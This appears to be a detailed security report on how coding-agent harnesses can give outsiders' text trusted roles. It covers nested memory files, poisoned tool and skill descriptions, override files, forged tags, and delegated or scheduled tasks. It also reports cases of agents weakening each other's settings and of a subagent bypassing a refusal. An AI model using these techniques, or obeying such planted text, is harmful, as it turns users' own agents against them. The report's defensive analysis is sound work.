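Most of these comparisons are between system and user messages. The difference between tool results and user messages probably matters more, because the training of Wallace and colleagues distinguishes most sharply between those two: the model should ignore instructions in tool results and follow reasonable ones in user messages. An instruction that moves from a tool result into a user message also doesn't have to override the user's own request. If an outsider's text in the user role asks for an extra step while the agent fixes a bug, the model may treat the two as compatible requests from the same person and carry out both.

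The Codex runs in which a subagent started the server the main agent had refused to start are consistent with this account but can't confirm it. Claude Code and Codex are also where the two forgeries failed completely in He and colleagues' tests. An attacker who can't get the model to misread a label in those products has more reason to try to make the harness apply the wrong label.

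## What exactly counts as context privilege escalation?

The two preprints use different comparisons to decide whether a label is wrong. Li et al. compare the context source the attacker's text comes from with the one where it ends up. He et al. follow one piece of text and compare its present role with the role it had when it first reached the model. The two definitions give the same result for most attacks, but they differ on some cases that matter in practice, and a few cases fit neither.

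### Comparing two sources

Li and colleagues describe each context source as a triple:

Sₖ = (sₖ, ρₖ, σₖ)

Here s is the source's content, ρ (rho) is the role under which that content reaches the model, and σ (sigma) is the source's scope. Suppose an attacker controls source j, and its content makes its way into source k. This is message-role escalation if

ρⱼ < ρₖ and sⱼ ≃ sₖ

and cross-scope escalation if

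σⱼ < σₖ and sⱼ ≃ sₖ

For roles, "<" means less trusted, and for scopes it means narrower. The sign ≃ means the two contents are similar or equal. Both conditions can hold at once.

Part of the definition appears only in the text around the formulas. Two files that happen to contain the same sentence satisfy the formulas even if nobody copied anything, so attacker control and the movement of the text are requirements in addition to the formulas. The formulas also don't account for when the harness reads the destination. Li and colleagues discuss this timing, which they call a source's lifecycle, but leave it out of the triple. A copy in a file that the harness reloads at every model call therefore counts the same as one in a file that it won't read until the next launch.

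### A toy harness

A made-up harness with only four sources is enough to show how the definition works.

| Source | Role | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | tool | session |
| Project memory file | user | project |
| Project skill description | system | project |
| User-wide memory file | user | all projects |

Text could pass from any of these four sources to any of the other three, which makes 12 ordered pairs. Seven of these pairs satisfy at least one of the formulas.

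| Route | From | To | Role | Scope | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tool output | project memory | rises, tool to user | rises, session to project | both |
| 2 | tool output | skill description | rises, tool to system | rises, session to project | both |
| 3 | tool output | user-wide memory | rises, tool to user | rises, session to all projects | both |
| 4 | project memory | skill description | rises, user to system | unchanged | message-role |
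| 5 | user-wide memory | skill description | rises, user to system | falls, all projects to project | message-role |
| 6 | project memory | user-wide memory | unchanged | rises, project to all projects | cross-scope |
| 7 | skill description | user-wide memory | falls, system to user | rises, project to all projects | cross-scope |

Of the other five pairs, three lead back into tool output, which lowers both role and scope. The remaining two lead into project memory, one from the skill description, which lowers the role, and one from user-wide memory, which lowers the scope. An attacker with a web page starts in tool output, which is at the bottom of both orders, so every route out of it raises both role and scope.

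Routes 5 and 7 connect the same two sources in opposite directions, and both count as escalation because the agent copies text and leaves the original in place. For example, an attacker with a line in a project's skill description has the system role in that one project. If the agent copies the line into the user-wide memory file, the copy has less authority but reaches every project, and the attacker still has the system role in the first project through the original line.

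A candidate route is only a pair of sources in the right order. Text can travel along it only if the agent can write to the destination and the attacker can get it to do so. CORA, an analysis program that Li and colleagues built, found 1,761 candidate routes in 12 real harnesses.

CORA must have left out some pairs that the formulas allow. In Claude Code, it verified seven sources with session scope, five with project scope and three with user-wide scope. That gives 71 pairs in which the scope rises (7 × 5 + 7 × 3 + 5 × 3), but the preprint counts only 51 routes of any kind for Claude Code. The preprint doesn't explain the difference, but CORA may have excluded sources that an outsider can't control, or pairs like route 7 in which the other dimension falls.

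### Comparing a text with its own history

He and colleagues use three levels of trust: tool, user and "system-effective". The last covers system messages, developer messages and any other text that the harness places above the user's. In slightly simplified notation, P(c) is the level at which a piece of text c first enters the agent, and Pₜ(c) is the level the harness gives it at a later step t. Instruction privilege escalation occurs when

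Pₜ(c) > P(c)

The first level depends on how the text arrived, not on the file's name. If Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md automatically, its text starts at the user level. If the agent first opens the same file with a file-reading tool, the text starts at the tool level. He and colleagues count the rise in level itself as the escalation, even if the model ignores the text.

If the text in each route of the toy harness first entered the agent through the source on the left, the five routes in which the role rises are instruction privilege escalations. Routes 6 and 7 are not, because this definition doesn't account for scope. This gap matters because a line that spreads from one project's memory file to the user-wide file can affect all of the user's later work, whatever the line's role.

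Following the text's whole history does help with longer chains. Suppose an agent receives a web page's text as tool output, copies it into a skill description, and then copies it from there into the user-wide memory file. The second copy lowers the text's role from system to user, but the chain still counts as escalation because the text started at the tool level, which is below user. Li and colleagues' role formula gives the same answer when applied to the text's first and last roles, but not when applied only to the final step.

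The definitions also differ on the highest privilege levels. Li and colleagues count a move from a developer message to a system message as an escalation, whereas He and colleagues put both roles at the same level.

### Hard cases

Suppose an outsider wrote one of the commit messages that Claude Code puts in the system prompt. Its text has the most trusted role from the moment it reaches the model, so it can't rise. By He and colleagues' definition, there is no escalation, however hostile the message is. But the same message does count as escalation if the agent first runs a Git command that prints it. The text then enters as tool output in one session and rises when Claude Code puts it in the system prompt at the next launch.

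Li and colleagues include commit messages among their attack routes, but their formula doesn't quite fit either, because it requires the text to have come from a less trusted source, and this text may never have been in one. The formula works if we treat the pull request (a contributor's proposed change) as the first source and give it the tool role, since the agent would normally read a pull request through a tool. This is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about which role the text should have had, which isn't part of the formula.

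Under a simpler standard, text is escalated if its role is more trusted than its origin warrants. A stranger's text warrants the tool role at most, so a stranger's commit message in the system prompt is a message-role escalation. But somebody has to decide what role each author's text warrants. That's easy for a stranger and harder for a colleague, and a harness that keeps no record of authors can't apply the decision. He et al. avoided the problem in their experiments by requiring every attack to begin as tool output and excluding files that the harness loads by itself, so their results are little help in understanding attacks through commit messages or a downloaded CLAUDE.md.

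Suppose a user finds a web page about faster tests and asks the agent to save the page's advice in the project's memory file. The text moves from the tool role to the user role and from session to project scope. This satisfies both formulas for the two-source definition, as well as the one that compares the text with its history. But the user asked for this, and a harness that prevented it would have a much less useful memory. Li and colleagues' wording excludes the case as long as the page's author isn't an attacker. For He and colleagues, it would be an escalation, but an attack only if it led to an action the user hadn't authorized.

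The case becomes harder if the page also contains a hostile sentence that the user never noticed, and the agent saves it with the rest. The user approved the advice but not that sentence. A user who asked for a note in the project's file also didn't approve one in the user-wide file. The user's request can sensibly be read as covering the text they had in mind and the place they named. But the harness receives only the agent's request to write a file, so it would have to show the user the exact text and destination to find out whether they match what the user meant.

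Rewording causes a different problem. An attacker's page might tell the agent not to run the security tests on a certain folder, and the agent might later write in its notes that the tests don't apply to that folder. The note is phrased as a fact instead of a command and shares few words with the original, but it would probably have the same effect. Li and colleagues don't define how similar two contents have to be. The notation used by He and colleagues has a related weakness, because c stands for the same text throughout, even though a main agent can reword a task it delegates.

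CORA's tests use more practical criteria. To find a source's role, CORA plants a random string in the source and looks for that exact string in the request to the model. To test a route, it plants an instruction to do something harmless, such as adding a tag to a response, then checks whether the instruction reached the destination and whether the agent later followed it. Checking the agent's behavior could detect both exact copies and reworded instructions. This suggests a better definition of "similar", in which the new text makes the model follow the instruction in the old text. A single test can still miss a dangerous copy if the model happens to ignore it.

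The alternative is to treat everything the agent writes after reading an untrusted page as possibly the attacker's. Rewording the text could not get around this rule, but the rule would flag almost everything a coding agent writes.

When an agent quotes a web page in its reply, the quotation becomes an assistant message in the next call, and Li et al. rank the assistant role above the tool role. They verified nine sources with the assistant role, so an agent that merely quotes what it reads can meet their condition. He et al. assign no level to the model's output, which seems more useful here because agents quote what they read all the time.

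### Prompt injection and operating-system privileges

Indirect prompt injection is about how an attacker's instruction reaches the model, while context privilege escalation is about the role and scope given to a piece of text. Either can happen without the other. If an agent follows an attacker's instruction on a web page and deletes a file, that is an injection, but there is no escalation if the text stays in a tool result. If a stranger's harmless commit message ends up in the system prompt, it gets a more trusted role than it should, but nobody has injected an instruction. Role confusion is a separate problem in which the harness labels text correctly but the model misreads the label.

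Many of the attacks in the two preprints begin with an injection. He et al. place text in a repository so that the agent will delegate a task, schedule one or install a component, and the agent obeys that text when it appears in a tool result. This makes it hard to accept their claim that the attack doesn't rely on prompt injection, as the term is usually used. They can fairly claim, however, that this first instruction doesn't have to look harmful.

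The word "privilege" comes from operating systems, where a program that gains root access on a Unix-like system has full control of the machine. Giving text the system role only increases its influence over the model, which may still ignore it. The agent's file permissions and sandbox (the limits on what its commands can touch) stay the same.

Context privilege escalation can still lead to wider permissions. If the text ends up in a configuration file, it may turn off the harness's approval requests. Some harnesses also let a second model read the conversation and approve actions, and that model may treat mislabeled text as the user's consent.

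### The confused deputy

Security researchers have known for decades that a program can misuse its authority on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a company that rented out computer time lost its billing records. Its compiler had permission to write in its own folder so that it could keep statistics there, and the billing file was in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

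The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using.

A coding agent is in a similar position when it reads a web page that contains instructions to edit a memory file. The page can't write to the user's disk, but the agent can, with the user's permission. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, March 2026) made this comparison months before either preprint and added one with PowerShell. PowerShell, a Windows command shell, runs a profile script when it starts. Someone can change the script from a session with ordinary rights, and if the user later starts PowerShell as an administrator, the changed script runs with administrator rights.

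Kaplan found the same pattern between coding agents. Claude Code and Codex generally refused direct requests to weaken their own security settings, but each would weaken the other's. Kaplan attributes this to agents recognizing their own configuration as sensitive but treating another agent's as an ordinary project file.

The comparison with Hardy's compiler has limits. Unlike the compiler, which did what its code specified, an agent can refuse. The harm to the billing file was also complete once the compiler had written to it, while an edited memory file takes effect later, when the harness loads it as instructions. But Hardy's account of when the compiler became unsafe carries over well. The compiler's code was correct until someone gave it permission to write in its own folder. Similarly, loading a memory file as the user's instructions was reasonable while only the user wrote to it, but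 became risky once an agent that reads strangers' text could write to it too.

Hardy's company first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some of its applications soon needed more than two. Similarly, there are fewer message roles than sources. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written debugging output only through a reference that the user supplied, and this user could not have supplied one for the billing file.

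### Stored text and integrity levels

The delayed half of the attack resembles second-order injection. In ordinary SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a form, and a vulnerable program builds that text into a database command and runs it. In the second-order version, one part of the program stores the text without harm, and another part later builds it into a command. TechnicalInfo's *Second-order Code Injection* describes the general pattern, in which malicious code enters storage and executes later. Curated SQL's *Second-Order SQL Injection Attacks* (2018) warns that data isn't safe just because it is already in the database.

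Second-order SQL injection is probably the closest match for cross-scope escalation. In that attack, a program trusts malicious text because it comes from the program's own database, and a harness can make the same mistake with text in a memory file. The fix for SQL injection doesn't fully carry over to language models. A program can send a database the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives both as text, and role labels only make it less likely to follow the wrong part.

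Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model is more general. It assigns integrity levels to programs and files based on how trustworthy they are. In one version, a program's level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it can then write only to files at or below that level. Under this rule, an agent that had read a web page could no longer write to a memory file.

In the toy harness, we can define a source's level as its role and its scope, and count one source as "at or below" another only if it is no higher in either. Biba's rule then forbids exactly the seven routes in the table and allows the other five pairs. Biba's levels don't have to form a single ranking. When neither of two sources is at or below the other, the rule forbids copying in both directions, which explains routes 5 and 7.

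This strictness is also a reason not to use the rule unchanged in a coding agent. Once a program's level drops, it never rises again, so reading a single web page would stop the agent from saving notes for the rest of the session. The user who wanted to save some testing advice could not have the agent save it. Allowing exceptions would require a record of where each piece of text came from.

Biba's rule can't guarantee good notes either. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, points out that a program can introduce unreliable information without having read any, although it can't leak a secret it hasn't read. For example, an agent can invent a bad build command and save it as a standing instruction. This endangers the user, but it isn't context privilege escalation because no outsider's text was involved.

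### Only prompt injection plus a file write?

A skeptic could say that the new term adds little, since an attacker injects an instruction, the agent writes it to a file and the harness reads the file back. That accurately describes many of the attacks, including the three routes out of tool output in the toy harness. A model that never obeyed instructions in tool results would close all three. The ingredients are also old. Kaplan calls the patterns familiar from classic security and credits Johann Rehberger with an earlier demonstration of one agent weakening another's settings. Both preprints describe their attacks as novel, which is too strong for those that work by writing a file that the harness later loads.

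The skeptic's description leaves out some cases. A commit message can get into the system prompt without the model obeying anything or the agent writing anything. A delegated task can reach a subagent as a user message without passing through a file.

It also leaves out what the attacker gains from the extra step. The first instruction can be mild, so an agent that would refuse to run a suspicious script may agree to save a note or delegate a task. He and colleagues tried to achieve 13 harmful objectives in each harness. In Claude Code and Codex, they allowed each method up to ten attempts per objective. A third method that kept the attacker's text in a tool result failed as completely as CoT Forgery and ChatInject. When the attacker's text led the agent to delegate the task, all 13 objectives succeeded in both products.

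This is good evidence that the two-step attack can work where a plain injection fails, but weaker evidence that the change of role made the difference. The three failed methods used conspicuous wording, such as forged reasoning, while He and colleagues adapted the delegation text to the model and used a subtler version for Claude Code. A better control would have kept the setup instructions and removed only the part about delegation, but they report no such control for the full set of objectives.

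Li and colleagues' test separates the copy's effect from the original's more cleanly. After the first run, CORA removes the original instruction, keeps the altered destination and starts the agent on an unrelated task. If the agent still follows the instruction, the copy must be the cause. An ordinary injection in a web page would stop working once the page was gone and the session had ended.

The term is useful even if most of the ideas behind it are old, mainly because it points to a different fix, which is to change the role the harness gives to a stranger's text. The harness's developers chose that role and can change it without retraining the model. Someone who thinks of the problem only as prompt injection will try to train the model to ignore hostile tool results, but that training can't help when the text arrives in a system or user message, which the model is supposed to follow.

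## How can a harness load an outsider's text as trusted context?

A harness assigns roles by source, so text that an outsider places in a trusted source gets that source's role, sometimes without the outsider having to persuade the model to do anything. Li and colleagues describe 16 attack vectors, most of which come from four mistakes in the loading rules: searching too widely for text to load, treating names and descriptions as instructions, letting a new file displace a trusted one, and separating segments with characters that anyone can type.

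Li and colleagues call most of their vectors deterministic. Once the outsider's text is in the right place, the harness loads it every time, whichever model is running. The model's response to the text still depends partly on chance.

### Searches that reach too far

Large projects often need different instructions in different folders. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives the example of a payments service with its own test command and a rule to tell the security team before changing access keys. A harness that read only one memory file per project would miss these rules, so most harnesses search several folders.

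Whose files a harness loads depends on which folders it searches. Codex searches only the folders from the project's root, normally the top folder of the Git repository, down to the folder where the user launched it. Gemini CLI also searches subfolders. Li and colleagues give the example of a maintainer who uses Gemini CLI to review a pull request that contains a GEMINI.md several folders down. Gemini CLI loads the file, and its text can then influence the review of that pull request.

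Gemini CLI searches the nearest folders first and stops after 200, so in a very large project it might never reach a deeply nested file. It would still search far more folders than a careful user is likely to check by hand.

A harness that searches upward for instruction files can also load one from outside the project. Li and colleagues write that Claude Code stops at the edge of the project, but Anthropic mentions no such limit, and the paper's own list of paths includes a CLAUDE.md at the root of the file system. If the search continues past the project, a CLAUDE.md in a shared parent folder applies to every project below it. This is a smaller risk than a nested file in a download, because an outsider would first have to get a file into the shared folder.

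Like Claude Code in the `chart-kit` example, Goose loads memory files from folders the agent opens while working. Nobody has to install or run the outsider's package. The only step that depends on the model is opening a file in the package's folder, and a user who asks about the package has practically requested that.

Claude Code, Qwen Code, Gemini CLI and Goose let a memory file import other files, which can have any name. A team that uses several harnesses can keep its instructions in AGENTS.md and import them into CLAUDE.md instead of duplicating them. But the imported text gets the same role as the memory file, regardless of what its author meant it for.

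In one of Anthropic's examples, CLAUDE.md imports the project's README. In a project set up that way, a contributor who edits the README also edits the agent's standing instructions. Claude Code wouldn't ask for approval, because the README is inside the project. A maintainer who checks every change to CLAUDE.md would have to check every imported file just as carefully.

Block-level HTML comments are one place to hide text in a CLAUDE.md, because they are invisible when a website displays the file as a formatted page. Claude Code removes them before loading the file. Anthropic presents this as a way to leave notes for human maintainers without using tokens. The agent still sees the comments if it opens the file with its reading tool, but as part of a tool result.

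The smallest fix is probably to keep the search for memory files but show the user the contents of any file found below the starting folder and ask before loading it. Claude Code has a setting that excludes memory files, but the user has to name the file or folder in advance, so it helps little against an unexpected file. For pull requests, the harness could read its instructions from the project's main branch and treat the pull request's versions of those instructions only as material to review.

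### Names and descriptions that act as instructions

An attacker can publish a package containing a file whose name reads like an instruction. If the agent downloads the package, Gemini CLI or Cline can put that name in a user message, even if the agent never opens the file.

The length of a name limits the instructions it can contain. In Li and colleagues' attack tests, CORA dropped some folder names and environment variables because they couldn't hold a full instruction. An attacker could split an instruction across several names, but Li and colleagues don't report how often that works. CORA also wrongly rejected Aider's language setting as too limited. Aider checks the value so loosely that it can hold a sentence, although an outsider would rarely control that setting.

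An outsider can fit more text in a commit message, and Claude Code gives that text the system role. GitHub's default view shortens a long subject line, so a maintainer who reads every changed line of code can still miss the end of the message. Once loaded, the message stays in the context for the whole session, even if the maintainer rejects the pull request before it ends. Claude Code loads only the five latest commit messages, so in a busy project later sessions would soon no longer include it.

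The harness loads file names and commit messages deterministically, but the model's response to them isn't deterministic. The harness could put both in tool results, which would keep the information but give it a less privileged role. Claude Code could also leave out the commit messages, since the model can get them with one command when it needs them.

Descriptions of skills and tools are harder to demote because they are supposed to affect what the model does. According to OpenAI's *Customization*, a clear description helps Codex choose a skill more reliably. But a description of when to use a skill is already a kind of instruction, and a hostile description can look much the same.

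In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. They used 45 real tool servers with 353 tools. In each test, they added a poisoned tool's description to the system prompt, alongside those of the legitimate tools, and gave the model an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instructions, so the poisoned tool itself never had to run.

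The average success rate was 36.5% across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini. The three kinds of description had different success rates:

| What the poisoned description does | Average success |
|---|---|
| Changes a detail of a legitimate action, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
| Imitates a common tool and sends the model to a different tool | 36.7% |
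| Poses as a background check that the model must complete before another action | 26.7% |

Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned tool's description. In 18.9% of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. The test didn't count this as a success, but it could still be dangerous.

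Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their results for reasoning support this, since turning it on raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, for example from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8B model. The evidence on size is weaker, because the 14B model was less vulnerable than the 8B model both with and without reasoning.

They also took attack instructions from InjecAgent, a test of injections in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, these succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it. The InjecAgent instructions were bare commands, whereas the successful descriptions specified when to act and gave a reason. Text in a trusted place may have little effect unless it looks as if it belongs there. Stock phrases demanding obedience added only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points to the average success rate.

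*MCPTox* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its success rates may not apply to current ones. It reports 1,348 test cases, but its counts for the three kinds of description add up to 1,497. More importantly for this report, it didn't test the same descriptions in a less trusted role, so it shows that a description can redirect a model, but not how much of the effect came from placing the description in the system prompt.

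A second study, *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), built sample servers for 12 kinds of attack and tried them with various combinations of harness and model. All 12 kinds worked, and existing scanners gave too little protection.

A harness could show users a tool's description when they install the tool and whenever the description changes. It could also tell the model that a tool's description has no authority over other tools. This rule would forbid all three kinds of attack in *MCPTox*, but it would work only if the model applied it.

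### Malicious skills in public registries

Poisoned descriptions usually reach a harness when somebody installs a component, so the danger depends partly on how many hostile components circulate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the files for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran these in isolated containers with fake access keys, reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

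The 157 confirmed cases are about 0.16% of the collection. The true share is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. One actor, which imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the cases. The registries removed all 157 after receiving the report.

The share of malicious skills can be much higher elsewhere. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 report from Cisco that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. These made up roughly 20% of the registry. Users' risk therefore depends heavily on where they get their skills, and a single average for all skills would be a poor guide to it.

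Most of these attacks are ordinary malware distributed as skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced most of them to a few large campaigns with familiar aims, such as stealing passwords. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, of which 82 were disguised as harmless, including 34 malicious installers. A model bundled with the skill can also be malicious, as in *BadSkill* (2026). Attacks like these gain little from a trusted message role, because the skill's own code can do the damage.

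Context privilege escalation is more relevant to skills that manipulate the agent through their text. Liu and colleagues identified two main strategies, this one and stealing access keys through code, and found that they tended not to occur together. Some skills in *MalSkillBench* redefined what the agent was, and one put a mandatory policy for the agent's responses ahead of its normal instructions.

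Counting malicious skills also misses harmless skills that have more authority than they need. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) makes this distinction. It matters for message roles too, because a harness that puts skill descriptions in the system role includes those of harmless skills, and an update can later change their text.

### New files that displace trusted ones

A harness needs a rule for when two memory files, or two skills with the same name, compete. Many harnesses choose one and drop the other, so an outsider can remove trusted instructions by adding a file or folder. The table's rules for Codex and Claude Code come from their vendors' documentation. The others come only from Li and colleagues.

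| Harness | Rule | What an added file or folder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | an override file replaces AGENTS.md in the same folder | hide that AGENTS.md |
| Claude Code | joins the CLAUDE.md files it finds | add instructions, but not remove the originals |
| Hermes Agent | loads the first match from a list that starts with HERMES.md | hide AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md |
| OpenCode | prefers AGENTS.md to CLAUDE.md; the last skill found with a given name wins | hide CLAUDE.md or replace a skill |
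| Pi-mono | prefers AGENTS.md to CLAUDE.md; stops searching a folder's subfolders if the folder contains a skill file | hide CLAUDE.md or the skills below that folder |
| Kimi CLI | uses the first skill folder that exists in an ordered list | hide the skills in later folders, even if the added folder is empty |
| OpenClaw | the last skill found with a given name wins | replace a skill found earlier |
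| Goose | the first skill found with a given name wins | block a skill found later |

These rules have reasonable purposes. OpenAI recommends an override file for temporary changes because deleting it restores the original instructions. Preferring one kind of memory file also lets a project support several harnesses without loading nearly the same instructions twice.

Replacing a trusted file can be more harmful than adding a hostile one beside it. Suppose a project's AGENTS.md requires a full security test and an outsider's file tells the agent to skip some of it. If the harness loads both files, the model may detect the conflict, but it can't if the outsider's file replaces the original, because the requirement is then missing from its context.

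Li and colleagues tested this with a pull request that contained vulnerable code and an override file. Codex approved it, but found the vulnerability when they submitted the same code without the override file. They don't say how often they repeated the comparison. The replacement is deterministic, but the model still has to follow the new instructions. Joining the files, as Claude Code does, isn't complete protection, because Anthropic warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

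In Codex, a very long project memory file near the root could also displace more specific instructions in the folders below. According to its documentation, Codex reads these files from the root down and stops adding them once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Neither preprint reports testing this kind of displacement.

When two skills have the same name, whether "first wins" or "last wins" is safe depends on which folders an outsider can put files in. OpenClaw searches the user's skill folders before the project's and uses the last match, so a skill in the project can replace one that the user installed for all projects. The replacement can keep the original's instructions and add to them, which makes the change harder to notice.

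The added file can arrive with a downloaded project or pull request, in which case the displacement may not require any action by the model. Otherwise, the attacker has to use an injection to get the agent to create the file. This may be easy when the attacker needs only an empty folder, as in Kimi CLI, because creating one looks harmless.

A better rule would let a less trusted file add to a more trusted one but never remove it. For skills with the same name, the harness could keep the more trusted version and report the duplicate. Kimi CLI could also ignore empty skill folders, much as Codex ignores empty memory files. OpenAI tells users to look for an override file if they see the wrong instructions, but this helps only if they notice the problem.

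### Boundaries made of ordinary characters

A single message often contains text from several sources. A system message, for example, may contain the vendor's rules, a memory file and a list of skill descriptions. Almost all the harnesses that Li and colleagues examined use tags in angle brackets to show the model where each part begins and ends.

Unlike the special markers between messages, these tags are ordinary text, so a skill's author can write a description that appears to close its own segment and then adds text that looks like instructions from the harness. The harness always inserts the description unchanged, but the model may or may not treat the false boundary as real.

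Imitating a tag doesn't change the message's role, so it isn't an escalation by either preprint's definition. But it can make an outsider's description look like one of the vendor's rules in the same system message. In their worked examples, Li and colleagues use false tags to make the model more likely to follow text that they got into the context by another route.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, provide independent evidence that tags imitating a harness's own can work. They took skills with harmless code and added instructions to the documentation telling the agent to change the code when it used the skill. The instructions were written as a setup step, in the skill's own vocabulary, and placed inside such tags. Across five models, the average success rate ranged from 18.7% to 43.7%.

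A smaller follow-up test removed one feature at a time, using 100 skills and the model Qwen3.6-35B in the OpenHands harness.

| Version of the instructions | Average success |
|---|---|
| All three features | 31.1% |
| Without the setup-step wording | 26.8% |
| Without the skill's own vocabulary | 18.3% |
| Without the imitation tags | 7.8% |

The tags made the largest difference, but they also called the enclosed text a system instruction, so the test can't separate the effect of a false boundary from that of a false claim of authority. The test also covers only one model. Chen and colleagues cut the success rate to zero by making the skill folders read-only and blocking attempts to copy the code elsewhere. This stopped the agent from changing the code, but the model would still see the false tags.

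A harness could fix the boundary by changing angle brackets in outside text before adding it, as websites do with visitors' comments. But program code also uses angle brackets, so the change could make code harder for the model to read. The harness could instead add a random string to the tags in each session so that an outsider can't predict them. Neither method would stop an outsider from falsely claiming in plain words that their text comes from the harness.

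The same weakness can affect a model's output. To work with many models, some harnesses don't rely on the provider's format for tool calls. Cline's system prompt includes instructions for the model to write its tool calls between certain tags. Cline then looks for those tags in the response and carries out the calls.

This means a model can trigger an attack just by quoting it. Li and colleagues asked Cline to read an issue report and print any injected instructions instead of following them. The model recognized the injection and printed it, but the quoted text contained Cline's tags, so Cline treated it as a request to write a file. The user had already given the agent permission to edit files. The attack worked with models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

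Cline parses the tags deterministically, but only if the model repeats the text closely enough to trigger the parsing. Cline could use the provider's structured tool calls for models that support them. For other models, it could alter any matching tags in a tool result before passing the result to the model. Cline, Codex and Gemini CLI have released versions meant to reduce the threats that Li and colleagues reported, but the preprint doesn't specify which routes these versions close.

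Some harnesses also read commands from files. A Claude Code skill can include a marked command that the harness runs when the agent uses the skill, replacing the command with its output. This lets the skill's author include current information about the user's computer. Aider has an optional mode that watches source files for marked comments and treats them as requests, so programmers can ask for changes without leaving their editor.

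Both features are convenient when the user wrote the text but risky when a stranger did. In Claude Code, the model still has to decide to use the skill, which Li and colleagues identify as the uncertain step in their attack. Once it does, the harness runs the command if the user's permissions allow it. Claude Code could limit these commands to skills the user deliberately installed, excluding those it finds while the agent explores a folder.

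## How does text change role when it is delegated, stored as a goal or scheduled?

Loading rules can give text a trusted role because of the file that contains it. Text can also start correctly in the tool role and gain a more trusted role later, when the harness reuses it. Harnesses often build a new context from old material, for example to brief a subagent or to remind the agent of an unfinished job. If the harness copies the words but not their provenance, it assigns the new role with no record of who wrote them. He et al. call this context reconstruction and consider it the root cause of the escalations they found.

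### Four ways into a new context

When an agent delegates work, it calls a tool that starts a subagent and writes the task in the call. Codex and other harnesses give this task the user role. This is usually reasonable, because the main agent is normally passing on part of what the user asked for, and the subagent needs a request to act on. But these harnesses also give the user role to a task that the main agent took from a stranger's README.

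The user's limits can get lost along with the provenance when a task is delegated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The main agent passes this request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user gave it permission only to read. The payment then goes through with a valid credential, and the payment service cannot detect that the user never authorized it.

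A persistent goal is a task that the harness resends as a user message whenever the agent ends its turn without finishing or abandoning it. A scheduled task is a stored prompt that the harness sends as a user message at a set time or at regular intervals. In several products, the agent can create both with tool calls, so an outsider can get text sent as a user message by planting it in a file that persuades the agent to make such a call. A scheduled attack is also harder to trace to that file, because it runs later.

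The fourth mechanism uses a custom subagent's definition file. If the agent installs a definition from an outsider's repository, the harness later loads that text as the subagent's system prompt.

| Mechanism | When the harness uses the text again | Role before | Role after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated task | when it starts the subagent | tool | user |
| Persistent goal | after each turn that leaves the goal unfinished | tool | user |
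| Scheduled task | at the chosen time | tool | user |
| Subagent definition | whenever the agent uses that subagent | tool | system |

Qwen Code only reminds the agent that a goal exists, and the agent has to fetch the text with a tool call. The text therefore presumably returns as a tool result, without gaining a higher role. Only the user can set a goal in Qwen Code, whereas Codex and Kimi also let the agent set one. Agents can schedule tasks for themselves in Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code and Kimi.

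### The delegation experiment

He and colleagues tested six harnesses, generally with a model the harness officially supports. In every test, the agent set up and launched a small to-do application from a repository that contained the attacker's text. Of the 13 harmful objectives, four involved stealing data or credentials, three tampering with software or network traffic, four deleting or disrupting things on the machine, and two giving the attacker remote control. In the main experiment, the harness had full access, meaning it ran the model's tool calls without an approval step.

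The attack had to enter as tool output and use ordinary, readable Python, so what the harmful code did was visible to any model that read it.

Three baseline methods left the attacker's text in a tool result. One, in the style of *MCPTox*, presented the harmful script as a required security check. The others were CoT Forgery and ChatInject. All three failed completely in Claude Code, Codex and Kimi. The *MCPTox*-style method did best elsewhere, achieving seven objectives in Gemini CLI and one each in Qwen Code and OpenCode. It often failed because the model recognized what the script would do. In Gemini CLI, the agent sometimes removed the harmful code and continued the setup.

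Delegation achieved all 13 objectives in every harness, with up to ten attempts at each. The totals in this table are calculated from the average attempts per objective reported in the preprint.

| Harness and model | Best baseline, of 13 | Attempts with delegation | Times the task reached a subagent | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 41 | 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 100% |
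| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 21 | 14 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 21 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 18 | 14 | 72.5% |

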